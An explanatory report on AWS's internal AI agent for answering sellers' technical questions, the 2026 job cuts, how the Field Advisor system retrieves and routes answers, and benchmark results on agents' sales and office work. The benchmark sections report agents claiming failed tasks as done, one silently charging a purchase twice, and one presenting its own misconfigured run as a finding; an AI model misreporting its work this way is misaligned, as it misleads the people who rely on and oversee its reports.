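# The AWS AI agent for technical sales questions and the 2026 job cuts

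## What AWS specialists do and what was reported in March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the division of Amazon that rents out computing power, storage, databases, networking and artificial intelligence over the internet. In March 2026 it was building an AI agent to help its sales staff answer customers' technical questions, which normally go to thousands of in-house experts called specialists. *AWS Accelerates Internal AI Agents Following Staff Cuts*, published by The Information on March 24, first reported the project. AWS had just cut jobs in the same groups. It confirmed that it was building the agent, said the tool would free specialists for harder work, and denied that AI was the reason for most of the cuts.

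### How a customer's question reaches a specialist

AWS dates its launch to 2006. By early 2026 its sales were running at $142 billion a year, according to CRN's *5 Huge AWS Departures And Hires Of 2026* (2026), and it held 28% of the global cloud infrastructure market, ahead of Microsoft at 21% and Google at 13%. It offers more than 200 services, and a customer rarely needs just one. A database, for example, needs a network, rules about who may log in, backups and encryption, each of which can involve a separate service with its own settings and prices. Hardly anyone could know all the services well, so AWS divides the work of talking to customers.

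In a guide for start-ups, AWS describes how its staff handle customers' questions. The seller, whose official title is account manager, looks after the relationship, deals with billing and costs, and brings in a solutions architect for technical questions. A solutions architect is a generalist engineer who looks at what the customer wants to build and recommends which services to use and how to connect them. When a question goes beyond the architect's knowledge, the architect calls in a specialist in a single service or field, such as security or machine learning. The service teams, the engineers who design and run the products, support the specialists. AWS bears the cost of a solutions architect's time and doesn't charge customers for it.

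Suppose a bank wants to move a database of customer accounts from its own data centre to AWS. Under its rules, the bank must control the encryption keys, keep them in hardware no other company shares, and have a record of every use of a key. The bank asks its seller whether AWS can meet those rules. The seller probably does not know and asks the solutions architect. The architect knows that AWS databases can encrypt what they store, and knows the standard service for managing the keys, which would be enough for a simple case. But this bank needs unshared hardware, its data must stay encrypted during the move, and a large bank may have to apply the same rules across hundreds of separate AWS accounts. The architect would therefore call a data protection specialist.

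Amazon advertised for such a specialist in the spring of 2026 under the title *Sr. WW Specialist SA, Data Protection, AWS WWSO Security Services*, with a deadline of May 26. The specialist must master products including AWS's key management service and CloudHSM, which gives a customer dedicated hardware for holding keys. The specialist leads projects with large customers and plans their move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The specialist also trains colleagues, writes reference designs, and tells the product teams what customers find missing. Amazon asks for at least six years of experience in a technical field and offers base pay of $153,600 to $228,600, depending on the city.

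That advertisement does not separately list quick answers to sellers, the task at the centre of the March report. They presumably fall under the general duty to spread expertise among AWS's customer-facing staff. The specialist is also expected to "capture and share technical insights at scale" and to build automation tools that spread good practice. Specialists were therefore already writing down what they knew so that colleagues could manage without calling them, and an agent that answers from specialist knowledge would need that kind of material.

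AWS uses the word "specialist" for both sales and technical staff. Bensinger and Singh (2025), in *Amazon's AWS cloud computing unit cuts at least hundreds of jobs*, reported that an earlier round of layoffs had hit AWS specialists, and described them as people who help customers create product ideas and sell existing services, which sounds more like sales than engineering. Amazon's recruiting page *Support and Solutions for Cloud Adoption* presents the worldwide specialist organisation as a team of both business and technical experts. In *Sr. Security Services SA, AWS Industries* (2026), an Amazon job advertisement from August, the new security architect works one to one with a "Security Specialist Seller". The March report concerned technical specialists, but someone described only as a laid-off "AWS specialist" may not have answered encryption questions. A count of lost specialist jobs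 that does not separate the two kinds cannot show how much technical work was left without anyone responsible for it.

Passing questions along this chain takes time, and customers had complained about AWS's technical help well before the agent. Gardizy, in *AWS Overhauls 60,000-Person Sales Team to Fix 'Fiefdoms,' Customer Complaints*, reported in late 2023 that Matt Garman, then head of sales, planned to change how AWS assigned technical staff because some clients were unhappy with the arrangement. McKinsey's *Lessons from our alliances*, an article on AWS's sales organisation from later in 2026, describes a financial institution remarking that a smaller competitor using AI had delivered a business and technical solution in two hours, while AWS needed several hand-offs between experts to produce something comparable. McKinsey is a business partner of AWS and tells the story largely as AWS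 executives see it, but the story is easier to believe because it is unflattering to AWS. These delays gave AWS a reason to want such an agent even if it had never planned to cut any specialists.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that can look things up, use other software and carry out several steps to complete a request. In the bank's case, a chatbot without outside tools would answer from its training data, which may be a year out of date. An agent could search AWS's current documentation, find out how an earlier bank solved the same problem, check which services this bank already uses, and draft a reply for the seller.

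Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS executive, told Fortune (2025) that most of the senior executives he meets look in their own organisations for "boring, repetitive tasks" that agents could do or speed up. A seller's question about whether a certain database encrypts its backups fits that description, since specialists have presumably answered it many times. Designing a bank's whole encryption key system fits it much less well. Both are called technical customer questions, so readers can't tell much from that phrase alone about how much of a specialist's job an agent would take.

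### The claims and who made them

The Information's original article is behind a subscription, so most readers know it only through shorter accounts by other outlets. The fullest is McNamee's *Amazon Web Services building internal AI agents to automate functions*. TradingPedia published another on the day of the report, and EMARKETER published a third, *AWS develops AI agents to automate sales workflows after mass layoffs*. All three draw on the same article and share its quotations, so their agreement confirms what The Information wrote but not that the story is right.

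Put together, the accounts contain five claims that matter here:

1. AWS is developing AI agents to automate functions in sales, business development and other groups where it recently cut jobs. This comes from unnamed sources.
2. One of the agents helps sellers respond quickly to customers' technical questions, and handles work that belongs to thousands of technical specialists. This also comes from unnamed sources, whom TradingPedia describes as familiar with the project.
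3. Technical specialists were among the people who lost their jobs in the cuts of January 2026. McNamee attributes this to a single source, and TradingPedia attributes a similar claim to a former AWS employee.
4. The automation appears to be aimed at the work of the groups that the layoffs hit. This is the view of former AWS employees.
5. The agent is real, and it "aggregates specialist knowledge from across AWS". This comes from an AWS spokesperson.

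The agent's existence is the best supported of these claims, because AWS confirmed it despite having the most to lose from the story. The agent's purpose, to help sellers with technical questions, is nearly as well supported, since AWS does not seem to have disputed it and its own description fits.

The fourth claim is the most pointed and has the weakest support. Former employees know what their groups did and which colleagues left, and they can see that the new tools do similar things. That is good evidence of overlap but much weaker evidence of intent, since people outside the company (some of them perhaps let go by it) are not well placed to know why managers cut particular jobs. The former employees seem to have put the claim cautiously. In McNamee's version, the efforts "appear to be" targeting that work.

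The AWS spokesperson said that the agent would let specialists "focus on the most complex, high-value customer challenges". This implies that the agent will handle the easier ones. So AWS and its former employees agree that some work moves from specialists to software, but they disagree about how much of the job cuts this explains.

An agent that "aggregates" what specialists across AWS know depends on those specialists having learned it first, and on someone updating it when services change. It is unclear from the word how the agent gathers this knowledge, or whether the source is formal documentation, old answers to sellers, or something else.

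The report also covered a second agent, which AWS had already launched to coordinate sales with outside partners. That agent is not involved in answering technical questions, though some retellings treat the two as one.

### Where the accounts differ

The most important difference between the reports is how much work they say the agent does. McNamee wrote that it handles "some of the workload" of thousands of technical specialists. TradingPedia wrote that it will perform work those specialists "used to handle", and gave cybersecurity and server networking as examples of their fields. TradingPedia's wording suggests that the specialists have stopped doing the work and the agent has replaced them. AllMind AI's *Amazon Web Services develops AI to automate sales functions*, an automated summary of another retelling, goes a little further and says AWS promised to free up the "remaining" specialists,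 a word that does not appear in the quotation from AWS.

The evidence supports the wording "some of the workload". TradingPedia itself reported that AWS was still building the agent, and an unfinished tool cannot yet have taken over the work of thousands of people. AWS also kept hiring for the role. Besides the data protection post, Amazon's *AI Solution Architect* (2026), an advertisement from July, sought a specialist for customers with complex problems "that require expert-level knowledge to solve". The duties in these advertisements go far beyond answering questions. The transfer may still be substantial, since "some" could mean a twentieth of a specialist's week or half of it, and nobody has published a figure.

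The accounts also differ on the layoffs. According to McNamee, technical specialists "were included" in the January cuts, which would be true even if only a few dozen had lost their jobs. TradingPedia quotes a former employee as saying that many of the specialist roles had disappeared. Each may accurately reflect a different sentence in the original. McNamee's weaker claim is safer to rely on, because "many" is one person's impression, with no number given.

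"Hundreds" is the appropriate figure for job cuts in the groups discussed here. TradingPedia reported hundreds of lost roles, as did STEEPWORKS's newsletter summary, *AWS Accelerates Internal AI Agents Following Staff Cuts*, which places them in the same groups the agents are meant for. EMARKETER's statement that AWS had laid off "tens of thousands of workers in the fall" is misleading because the figure covers all of Amazon and includes cuts reported after the fall. Roytburg (2025), in *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, put the October 2025 round at roughly 14,000 corporate jobs. The total reaches 30,000 only with the 16,000 that Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) reported in January.

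The mistake matters because the two numbers in the story count different things. The agent affects the work of thousands of specialists, while the job cuts affected hundreds of people across sales, business development and other groups, including the specialists. A reader who thinks tens of thousands lost their jobs will assume the agent replaced most of a department. If the figure of hundreds is right, most of the specialists still had their jobs when the story came out, while the agent was being built.

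STEEPWORKS also told its readers that the automation "directly correlates" with the layoffs, which is a stronger claim than the reporting supports. AWS cut jobs in certain groups and was building agents for the same groups at about the same time. That could be because AWS planned to replace the workers with agents, or because it was trimming its sales organisation for other reasons while putting AI into every part of it.

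### What nobody reported

The accounts don't give the agent's product name, its launch date, the number of sellers who use it, or any measure of how often its answers are right. The missing accuracy figure is the most serious omission. An agent that gets the bank's question right 95% of the time might save a specialist most of the routine calls, but one that is right 70% of the time would create new work, because a specialist would have to check every reply.

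It is also unclear whether a person reviews an answer before it reaches the customer. In every account, the agent helps a seller, who then deals with the customer, but a seller who could not answer the encryption question would have difficulty catching a mistake in the agent's reply. No one reported which fields the agent covers, beyond the examples of what specialists know, or how many questions specialists answered before AWS introduced it.

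Later publications have not filled these gaps. McKinsey describes AWS sales staff using agents to prepare customer strategies, find new business and build demonstrations overnight. It also mentions that AWS is building a shared layer of company knowledge for its agents to use. The specialist-knowledge agent may be part of that work, but McKinsey does not identify it.

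## How an agent answers a technical sales question

AWS has published almost nothing about how the specialist-knowledge agent works, and no source so far shows whether it is part of Field Advisor, AWS's internal assistant for sales staff, or a separate system. AWS has published much more about Field Advisor, including some of the code. Because AWS built both for its own sellers, Field Advisor is the best available guide to how the agent answers a seller's question, though the details may differ.

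### News of the agent since March 2026

AWS does not appear to have named, released or described the specialist-knowledge agent since it confirmed the project in March. It had an obvious occasion to do so at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas, in the first week of December. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) picked out the biggest launches, including a chip, a downloadable AI model and new tools for partner firms, but none was an assistant for AWS's own sellers. In an interview before the conference, *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026), Garman described agents as a new kind of customer that rents computing power by itself.

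This silence is weak evidence, because AWS uses re:Invent mainly to announce things customers can buy, not internal sales tools. Thousands of employees were already using Field Advisor when AWS first wrote publicly about its design. The specialist-knowledge agent was unfinished in March but could be in daily use by now.

AWS's sales organisation also uses several other agents, which makes it harder to tell which one an announcement is about. AWS's *Build unified intelligence with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents CAKE, the Customer Agent and Knowledge Engine, as a way for sellers to ask about their customers' usage, contacts and plans. NarrateAI produces business reports, according to AInauten's *How AWS SMGS uses an AI-powered conversational assistant to transform business management*. The Partner Central agents, which AWS (2026) released on March 16, are for outside firms that sell jointly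 with AWS.

The closest match may be Quick, a general office assistant that AWS also sells. AWS's *Transform your sales organization with Amazon Quick* says its sales teams use Quick to keep up with new launches, which is one of the things specialists help them do. But *AWS Quick's new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026) announced the latest version on November 30, and its main additions were documents, spreadsheets and slides that people and agents edit together, which is quite different from an agent that pools what specialists know.

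### Searching documents and writing from them

Field Advisor began in April 2024 as a fairly simple system. Travaglini, an AWS product manager, describes it as a conversational assistant for employees in sales, marketing and global services. It ran on Amazon Q Business, which AWS was selling at the time to companies that wanted a chatbot for their own documents.

The agent's main method was retrieval from a knowledge base. The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then uses the passages to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

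Most such systems search by meaning. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. The seller from the bank example might ask about "hardware that no other company shares" while the documentation contains the phrase "single-tenant hardware". A search for exact words could miss the right page, but a search by meaning would probably find it.

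Retrieval suits product questions because the answers are usually already written down. For example, AWS documents whether a service offers dedicated hardware for encryption keys. When AWS changes a service, replacing one document is much easier than retraining a language model. The seller can also open the source and check it, but can't inspect what a model learned in training.

Retrieval is less useful when no document contains the answer. For example, the bank may want to know how to arrange its keys across several hundred accounts, given how its departments work. An agent can find reference designs and adapt them, but it has to work out the recommendation itself, and checking a linked source is no longer enough to tell whether that recommendation is right.

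The agent's answers therefore depend heavily on what AWS puts into the knowledge base. In 2024, AWS filled Field Advisor's knowledge base with sales guides, slide decks for first meetings, customer references, details of incentive programmes, and public material such as service documentation and blog posts. Most of that is written for sellers or open to any customer. Field Advisor could tell the bank's seller that CloudHSM exists and what it does. It probably could not explain what usually goes wrong when a bank moves a live database to keys it controls, unless a specialist had put that in a blog post. If the newer agent does draw on what specialists know, its main advance may be in the documents it uses, and its machinery may be much like Field Advisor's.

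The 2024 version already attached its sources automatically whenever it drew on the knowledge base, and it used only documents that the person asking had permission to read, so that person could check the answer against them. Its intended users included specialists. In an earlier post on the same programme, AWS listed them with account managers and solutions architects among the field staff whose repetitive tasks it hoped to automate.

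In October 2024, AWS launched an assistant within Field Advisor that drafts account plans, the yearly strategy documents that had taken an account manager up to 40 hours per customer. PYMNTS's *AWS Debuts Quick Suite as a Secure, Lower-Cost Rival to Copilot* relays a Bloomberg report that Quick Suite, an earlier form of Quick, replaced Q Business, the product underlying Field Advisor.

### One model in charge of many agents

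By 2026 the sales organisation had so many agents that finding the right one had become a chore. Belaunde, writing on AWS's own site, counted more than 20, each for a particular kind of task, and described sellers switching between them when they should have been talking to customers. AWS rebuilt Field Advisor as a single place to ask, with a supervising model that passes each request to the agent or tool that should handle it. AWS's *Powering agentic AI sales strategy with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from May 2026, describes the solution in full.

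The supervising model is Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, in the latest version that AWS offers on its platform. The software gives the model the seller's request and a list of everything it can use. The model replies with either an answer or an instruction to use something on the list. If it replies with an instruction, the software carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model has enough information to write a final answer. The model can also start several searches at once.

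Some of the tools on the list run inside Field Advisor, such as the knowledge base search and the lookup of customer records. More than 20 others connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to software. The rest are specialised agents, such as those for compliance, product recommendations and meeting scheduling. The supervising model receives all of these in the same format, so an agent is listed like any other tool, with a name, a short description and a space for one question.

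According to AWS, adding a new agent to this system requires only an entry in a configuration file. AWS could therefore connect the specialist-knowledge agent to Field Advisor without changing the rest of the system. Sellers might then never see it as a separate product, which would explain why it has no public name. This is only a guess. The closest evidence is that AWS lists "technical analysis" among the tasks that specialised agents handle, without describing the agent that does it.

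### The bank's question, step by step

Suppose the seller asks Field Advisor whether a customer can keep its database keys in hardware that no other company shares and get a record of every use of a key.

The seller can ask the question in the CRM (customer relationship management system), the database where sales staff record customers, meetings and deals. The seller can also ask in Slack, a workplace chat program, or on a separate web page. A login service first checks who the seller is and issues a digital pass, which is sent with the request to every tool and agent involved. If the login fails, the seller finds out immediately and gets no answer.

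The failure is harder to notice when the login succeeds but the seller has limited access. AWS keeps information about some customers away from teams that don't serve them. In CAKE, for example, sales representatives can see only the customers in their own territories. The best document for this question might be a write-up of the same job at another bank, which this seller isn't allowed to open. The agent would then answer from the documents it can reach, and its reply could look complete without that write-up. A seller who sees only public web pages among the sources might suspect that a better source exists and ask a specialist.

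Next, the supervising model has to work out what the seller wants. The request contains two requirements, unshared hardware and a record of each use, but the model might treat it as a general question about database encryption. AWS's *Evaluating AI agents* describes such mistakes in Amazon's customer service, where a misread request goes to the wrong agent, the customer gets an irrelevant reply, and more people ask for a human. Here the seller has a decent chance of catching the error, since an answer that never mentions hardware obviously leaves out half the question. Rephrasing the question may be enough to fix it.

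The model then chooses from its list. For this question, it should search the knowledge base and perhaps consult an agent for technical or compliance matters. It might instead pick the product recommendation agent and return a list of security services the bank could buy. AWS attributes many such errors to vague tool descriptions. *Improve agent quality in production with Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* (Lester, Singh and Singh, 2025) gives an example in which an AI travel agent's accuracy in choosing tools fell from 0.91 to 0.3. The example was chosen to demonstrate AWS's monitoring product, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how often Field Advisor errs.

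Field Advisor displays each tool as the agent uses it, so an attentive seller can see when a request has gone to the wrong place. The seller can also bypass the supervising model and put the question directly to a chosen agent. This only works if the seller knows which agent to choose, and AWS built the new version so that sellers wouldn't have to know that.

The supervising model can also lose part of a question when passing it on. According to AWS, each specialised agent receives the request as a single piece of text. If the supervising model shortens the seller's message and drops the words about unshared hardware, the right agent may still give a sensible answer to the shortened question, and the seller might not notice that a condition was dropped.

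The agent next retrieves documents, some of which may be outdated. AWS changes its services constantly, so an internal guide from two years ago may describe a limit that no longer exists. If the guide is dated and the reply links to it, the seller can check how old it is. Customer data can also be out of date. CAKE's data stores refresh on a schedule, so a service that the bank adopted yesterday may not appear yet.

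The search can also fail outright. In a post on testing agents, AWS says an agent might confidently make up an answer if its tools fail or return corrupted data. Field Advisor skips a tool that keeps failing during a request, so one broken tool doesn't block everything, but the answer will lack whatever that tool would have supplied. Field Advisor also cuts very long results short before the model receives them, so an exception on the last page of a manual could be lost. A seller could notice a failed tool in the progress display, but would have to open the manual to notice the missing exception.

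Fortune (2026) described a further risk with requests that need many steps: agents that reason for a long time without checking the system build up assumptions about it and drift further from the truth with each step. An agent might assume that the bank's database is a type that works with CloudHSM, then plan the whole migration on that basis. If the progress display shows no lookup of the bank's account, the seller has good reason to ask where that assumption came from.

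Finally, the supervising model combines the results into one answer. Field Advisor then attaches the source references, using a separate piece of code that, according to AWS, takes them from the search results. A reference therefore shows that the agent found a certain document, but not that every sentence in the answer follows from it. For example, the model might read one page about dedicated hardware and another about usage records and wrongly conclude that a single setting provides both, even though both references are real.

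The answer then appears in Slack, the CRM or the web page, depending on where the seller asked. AWS also filters questions and replies to block harmful or off-topic content, but these filters don't target technical errors, such as a wrong statement about encryption keys. The seller is the last check and can follow the links and compare the reply with the customer's requirements, but may not know enough to judge whether it is technically correct.

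### Memory and approvals

Field Advisor keeps the whole exchange during a conversation, so the seller can ask "and what would that cost?" without naming the bank again. It also stores summaries and important facts, including the seller's preferences, for later conversations.

Both can cause errors. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit a requirement from the first message. The long-term store may keep a fact that has since changed. For example, the bank may have wanted its keys in Frankfurt in April, then moved the project to Dublin in June. A seller would probably notice Frankfurt in the reply, but other outdated or missing details can be harder to spot, so it is sensible for sellers to repeat the requirements in any important question.

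AWS controls changes to records more strictly than answers. If the seller asks Field Advisor to add the bank's key requirements to the CRM, the agent shows the seller the proposed change and makes it only after the seller approves. The agent also needs approval before it reads certain sensitive customer records. These checks apply even when the request comes from a specialised agent several steps away. The seller can catch a mistake before it does damage, such as when the agent has confused two customers with similar names, but a tired seller may click "approve" without reading.

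The seller must approve changes to CRM records, even to a phone number, but AWS describes no equivalent step in which a specialist approves technical answers, such as how a bank's encryption will work. The agent is partly meant to spare specialists from interruptions, and reviewing every answer would bring those interruptions back. Field Advisor's strictest safeguard therefore protects AWS's records, and customers depend on the seller to catch wrong answers.

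AWS's newest safeguard would not fill that gap either. Greenlight, which AWS launched at re:Invent, turns rules that a company writes in plain language into limits that an agent cannot get around, as Haranas explains. Such a rule could stop an agent from changing a record without permission, but it would not show whether a document about key storage is out of date.

### How AWS measures the quality of answers

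AWS monitors Field Advisor with four measures: answer relevance, context precision, faithfulness and action correctness. It has not published its formulas or scores, but three of the terms are common in retrieval research, and their standard definitions give a good idea of what AWS is measuring.

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. *Ragas* (2023), the paper behind a widely used set of such measures, uses a language model to split the answer into separate claims and check each one against the passages. If the reply to the bank makes five claims and the passages support four, its faithfulness score is 0.8.

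To measure answer relevance, the same method works backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it would fit. The software then compares those with the real question, using embeddings, and averages the similarities:

relevance = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of invented questions, and each s is the similarity between one of them and the real question. An answer about the price of database storage would score low on a question about unshared hardware, because the questions invented from that answer would be about prices.

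Context precision measures how well the search ranks useful passages above the others. A common way to calculate it is to take each position that holds a useful passage, find the share of results up to and including that position that are useful, and average those shares. If the first and third of three passages are useful, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. If the second and third are useful, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.58.

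Action correctness presumably covers whether the agent did the right thing, such as updating the right customer's record. It is not part of this standard set.

*ragR* (2026) explains that scoring both the retrieved passages and the written answer helps engineers tell failures of search from failures of writing. Engineers should look at the model if the agent found good passages but still made unsupported claims, and at the search if the passages were irrelevant.

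But an answer can do well on all of these and still be wrong. Suppose an old internal guide says that a certain database cannot use customer-controlled hardware, and AWS has since added that feature. The agent finds the guide, which is about the right subject, and repeats the claim accurately. The answer scores well on context precision, relevance and faithfulness, and the seller tells the bank that AWS can't meet its rules. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, also notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect source.

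AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, a page of its documentation for programmers, lists thirteen ready-made measures for agents, including separate ones for correctness, meaning factual accuracy, and faithfulness to sources. The four measures that AWS names for Field Advisor do not include correctness. AWS also sells a service for testing correctness. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), developers have been able to use it since March 2026 to compare an agent's replies with reference answers that they supply.

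The AWS team tests Field Advisor on live traffic and on prepared sets of questions, which may well include correct answers to check its replies against. AWS advises other companies to start with live traffic because real questions expose problems that invented ones miss. That is reasonable advice for finding faults, but live questions come without correct answers. A second language model can grade the replies, though it may lack the same information as the first, such as details of a feature that AWS released last month.

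Reference answers for the specialist-knowledge agent would naturally come from the specialists. Someone has to decide what the right reply to the bank was, and update that answer when the service changes. In its advice on evaluating agents, AWS calls for regular human audits and close work with subject experts. Specialists would therefore have fewer routine questions to answer, but some of them would have to grade the agent's answers regularly.

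### What AWS's figures measure

AWS published three main figures for the new Field Advisor in May 2026. The first was the number of prompts sales representatives had submitted since launch, which was more than 120,000. A prompt is anything a user types, so the total includes requests to update a record or summarise a meeting, and AWS does not give the share that were technical questions. The total is also small per person if many people used the system. For example, 5,000 users would average about 24 prompts each.

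AWS gave a higher figure in its earlier post on the first version, reporting that users had already asked "hundreds of thousands of questions". A running total cannot fall, so "since launch" in the later post probably refers to the rebuilt system, or else AWS changed how it counts. Either way, the two numbers do not show a trend.

The second figure is a 41 percent reduction in latency, the time a user waits for a response, compared with AWS's previous infrastructure. A ten-second wait would become about six seconds. Part of the gain may come from a technique that avoids reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn. The shorter wait makes the tool more pleasant to use but matters little to the choice between an agent and a specialist. A seller who would otherwise wait hours for a specialist saves nearly all of that time with either version of the tool, provided the answer is right.

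The third figure is the most likely to mislead in a discussion of jobs. AWS reports that Field Advisor saves some sales representatives up to two hours a week, but does not give the average. The saving comes from the part of the system that creates and updates records with the seller's approval. It is therefore time that sellers used to spend on data entry, not time that specialists used to spend on technical questions.

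None of the three figures measures whether technical answers are correct. AWS says that searching the knowledge base gets customers' questions answered faster and "with more accurate information", but it gives no figure for accuracy. The testimonials offer little evidence of accuracy either. One team praises how easily it could connect its pricing agent, and a manager describes checking nearly 450 accounts. A solutions architect used Field Advisor to turn meeting notes into CRM tasks, saving at least 15 minutes, and spent that time on a fuller proposal for the customer's technical requirements.

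## How much of a specialist's work an agent can do

AWS's published figures cover prompts, waiting times and record entry, so they don't measure how much of a specialist's work its agents could do. A more useful approach is to split the job into tasks and look at how agents do on similar work elsewhere. Amazon's advertisement for a data protection specialist mentions designs, customer projects, training and reports to product teams. Adding the work common to any large technical sale gives six tasks: answering factual questions about products, comparing designs, estimating costs, running workshops and trials, winning the customer's trust, and telling product teams what customers need. AWS does not appear to have published how specialists divide their time among these tasks.

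### Factual questions about products

An agent can answer the bank's question about unshared key hardware if it finds the current documentation and accounts for every condition in the question. A mistake is hard to see at first, so the seller passes the answer on, and the error may surface only months later, when the bank's engineers try to set up the database and find that the option isn't available.

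In 2025 agents were still poor at work of this kind. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 19 types of sales, service and pricing task, using a CRM filled with the records of invented companies. The best agent completed about 58% of the tasks when the request came in a single message, and about 35% when it had to get the details through conversation. The tasks probably closest to what AWS's agent does involved searching articles, emails and call transcripts for an answer. The best models scored about 35% on those even with single-message requests. That score somewhat understates how often they were right, because the researchers marked free-text answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer.

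The drop in performance during conversation probably matters more to AWS, since customers rarely include everything in their first message. In 9 of the 20 failed tasks that the researchers examined, the strongest model never obtained all the information it needed. If the bank asks for "our own keys", a specialist would ask whether the auditors want dedicated hardware or only control over the keys, because the answer changes which product the bank should buy.

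Newer agents do better. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen models in October on 555 tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes records. The models completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. Much of the increase from the earlier 35% must come from differences between the tests, because GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from spring 2025, scored 64%, more than the best models of its time managed on CRMArena-Pro.

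Customer support was the hardest area in the October test, with an average score of 56% and a best score of 68%. Sales looked much easier, and one model completed every task, but the test included only 18 sales tasks.

A seller normally sees only the agent's reply, which can look fine even when the agent has done the work wrong. Banerjee and colleagues found that judging by replies alone would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points for the four models they examined this way. In one case the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice and mentioned nothing unusual to the customer. The top model averaged 85.5% over three runs but completed only 78% of the tasks all three times, so a seller who asks the same question twice could get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the other.

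A harder test is *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from Zapier, a company that connects business software. Its tasks can span a CRM, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging program, and the agent has a policy document to follow. In April 2026 the best score in customer support was 10%, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*. By early December the best scores on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* were 46% in customer support and 59% in sales. Zapier may have revised the test in between, so the exact rise is uncertain. Still, scores are changing so fast that any estimate of what AWS's agent can do will be out of date within months.

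The agents in that test usually reported a task as done even when they had failed it. Zapier analysed the failures of three earlier models and found that this happened in 72% of them for Anthropic's Opus, 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% for Google's Gemini. A seller therefore can't rely on the agent to flag the answers that need a specialist.

None of these tests consists of plain product questions. Looking up whether a database encrypts its backups is much easier than correctly updating records in several systems, and an agent with current documentation probably gets most product questions right. This is the part of the job that AWS could most plausibly hand over to an agent, though it would still be difficult to spot the wrong answers.

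### Designs and costs

Suppose the bank is choosing between having its own staff run the key hardware and letting AWS's key management service handle most of that work. The choice depends on whether the bank has people who can run the hardware, how strict its auditors are, and what its staff already know. An agent can list the differences well, but most of the deciding facts are known only to the bank's employees. A design review may catch a bad choice. Otherwise, the bank will discover it at an audit or during an outage.

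The closest evidence comes from tasks in which an agent checks a proposal against rules. CRMArena-Pro tested older models on a group of these tasks, including quotes with invalid product combinations, and no model scored above 44%. In the October 2026 test, 165 tasks contained explicit prohibitions. Banerjee and colleagues found that agents respected the prohibitions 91% of the time but completed the whole task correctly only 67% of the time. So newer agents mostly avoid what the rules forbid, and fail more often by getting the permitted part wrong. In the bank's case, an agent might produce a design that correctly keeps all data in Germany but leaves out the backup.

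To estimate costs, an agent needs current prices, the customer's expected usage and a complete list of components. If one key hardware unit costs $1.50 an hour (an invented price), it costs $1,095 over a 730-hour month. If the bank also needs a backup unit, the total is $2,190. An agent that left out the backup would estimate half the true cost even with correct arithmetic, so a calculator tool would not help. The bank would discover the mistake on its first bill unless someone who had built such a system read the estimate first.

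On tasks that combined database searches with calculations, the best model Huang and colleagues tested got 58% right in the business-to-business setting. In Zapier's example of how such errors happen, an agent has to report the value of a €120,000 deal in dollars, and the spreadsheet contains two exchange rates. The newer rate gives $156,000 and the outdated one gives $132,000, and both figures look reasonable in an email.

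AWS says that Account Summaries, its tool for briefing sales staff before they meet a customer, compares the numbers in each summary with the source data and flags any that may be made up. This works for a summary because every figure should already be in the source data. A cost estimate produces a new total, so the same check would have to either flag every estimate or ignore the total. AWS also requires users to check each summary before using it. That is reasonable for a seller who knows the customer, but a seller checking a cost estimate may not know that key hardware needs a spare.

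### Workshops and trials

In a trial, the customer tests a design on a small scale before paying for it. To run one, an agent would need access to a test account, realistic data and an agreed measure of success. Agents can already do parts of this work. McKinsey described AWS sales staff using them to build demonstrations overnight. But a trial mostly requires judgement about what to test and what the result means.

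Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested agents on its own open-ended work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement.

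GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An agent running the bank's trial could make a similar mistake by renting too small a machine and reporting that encryption makes the database slow. The bank might then reject a sound design, because the only clue to the mistake would be the machine's size, which few sellers would think to check.

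Newer models had not closed the gap by November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on the institute's tasks, and none met the employee standard. Work that meets 65% of the requirements can still be useful, but a person has to find what is wrong with it, which can take much of the time needed to do the work itself. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

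Results from other tests of long professional tasks vary widely. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put the best agent at 75.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed only 15.8% of freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% when the test first appeared. Many of those projects involved video, audio or 3D modelling, while Mercor's tasks use office software, which language models handle best. The bank's trial involves mostly text and code, so Mercor's result is probably the better guide to how well an agent can do the work itself, although the bank will judge the finished work as a whole, as the freelancers' clients would.

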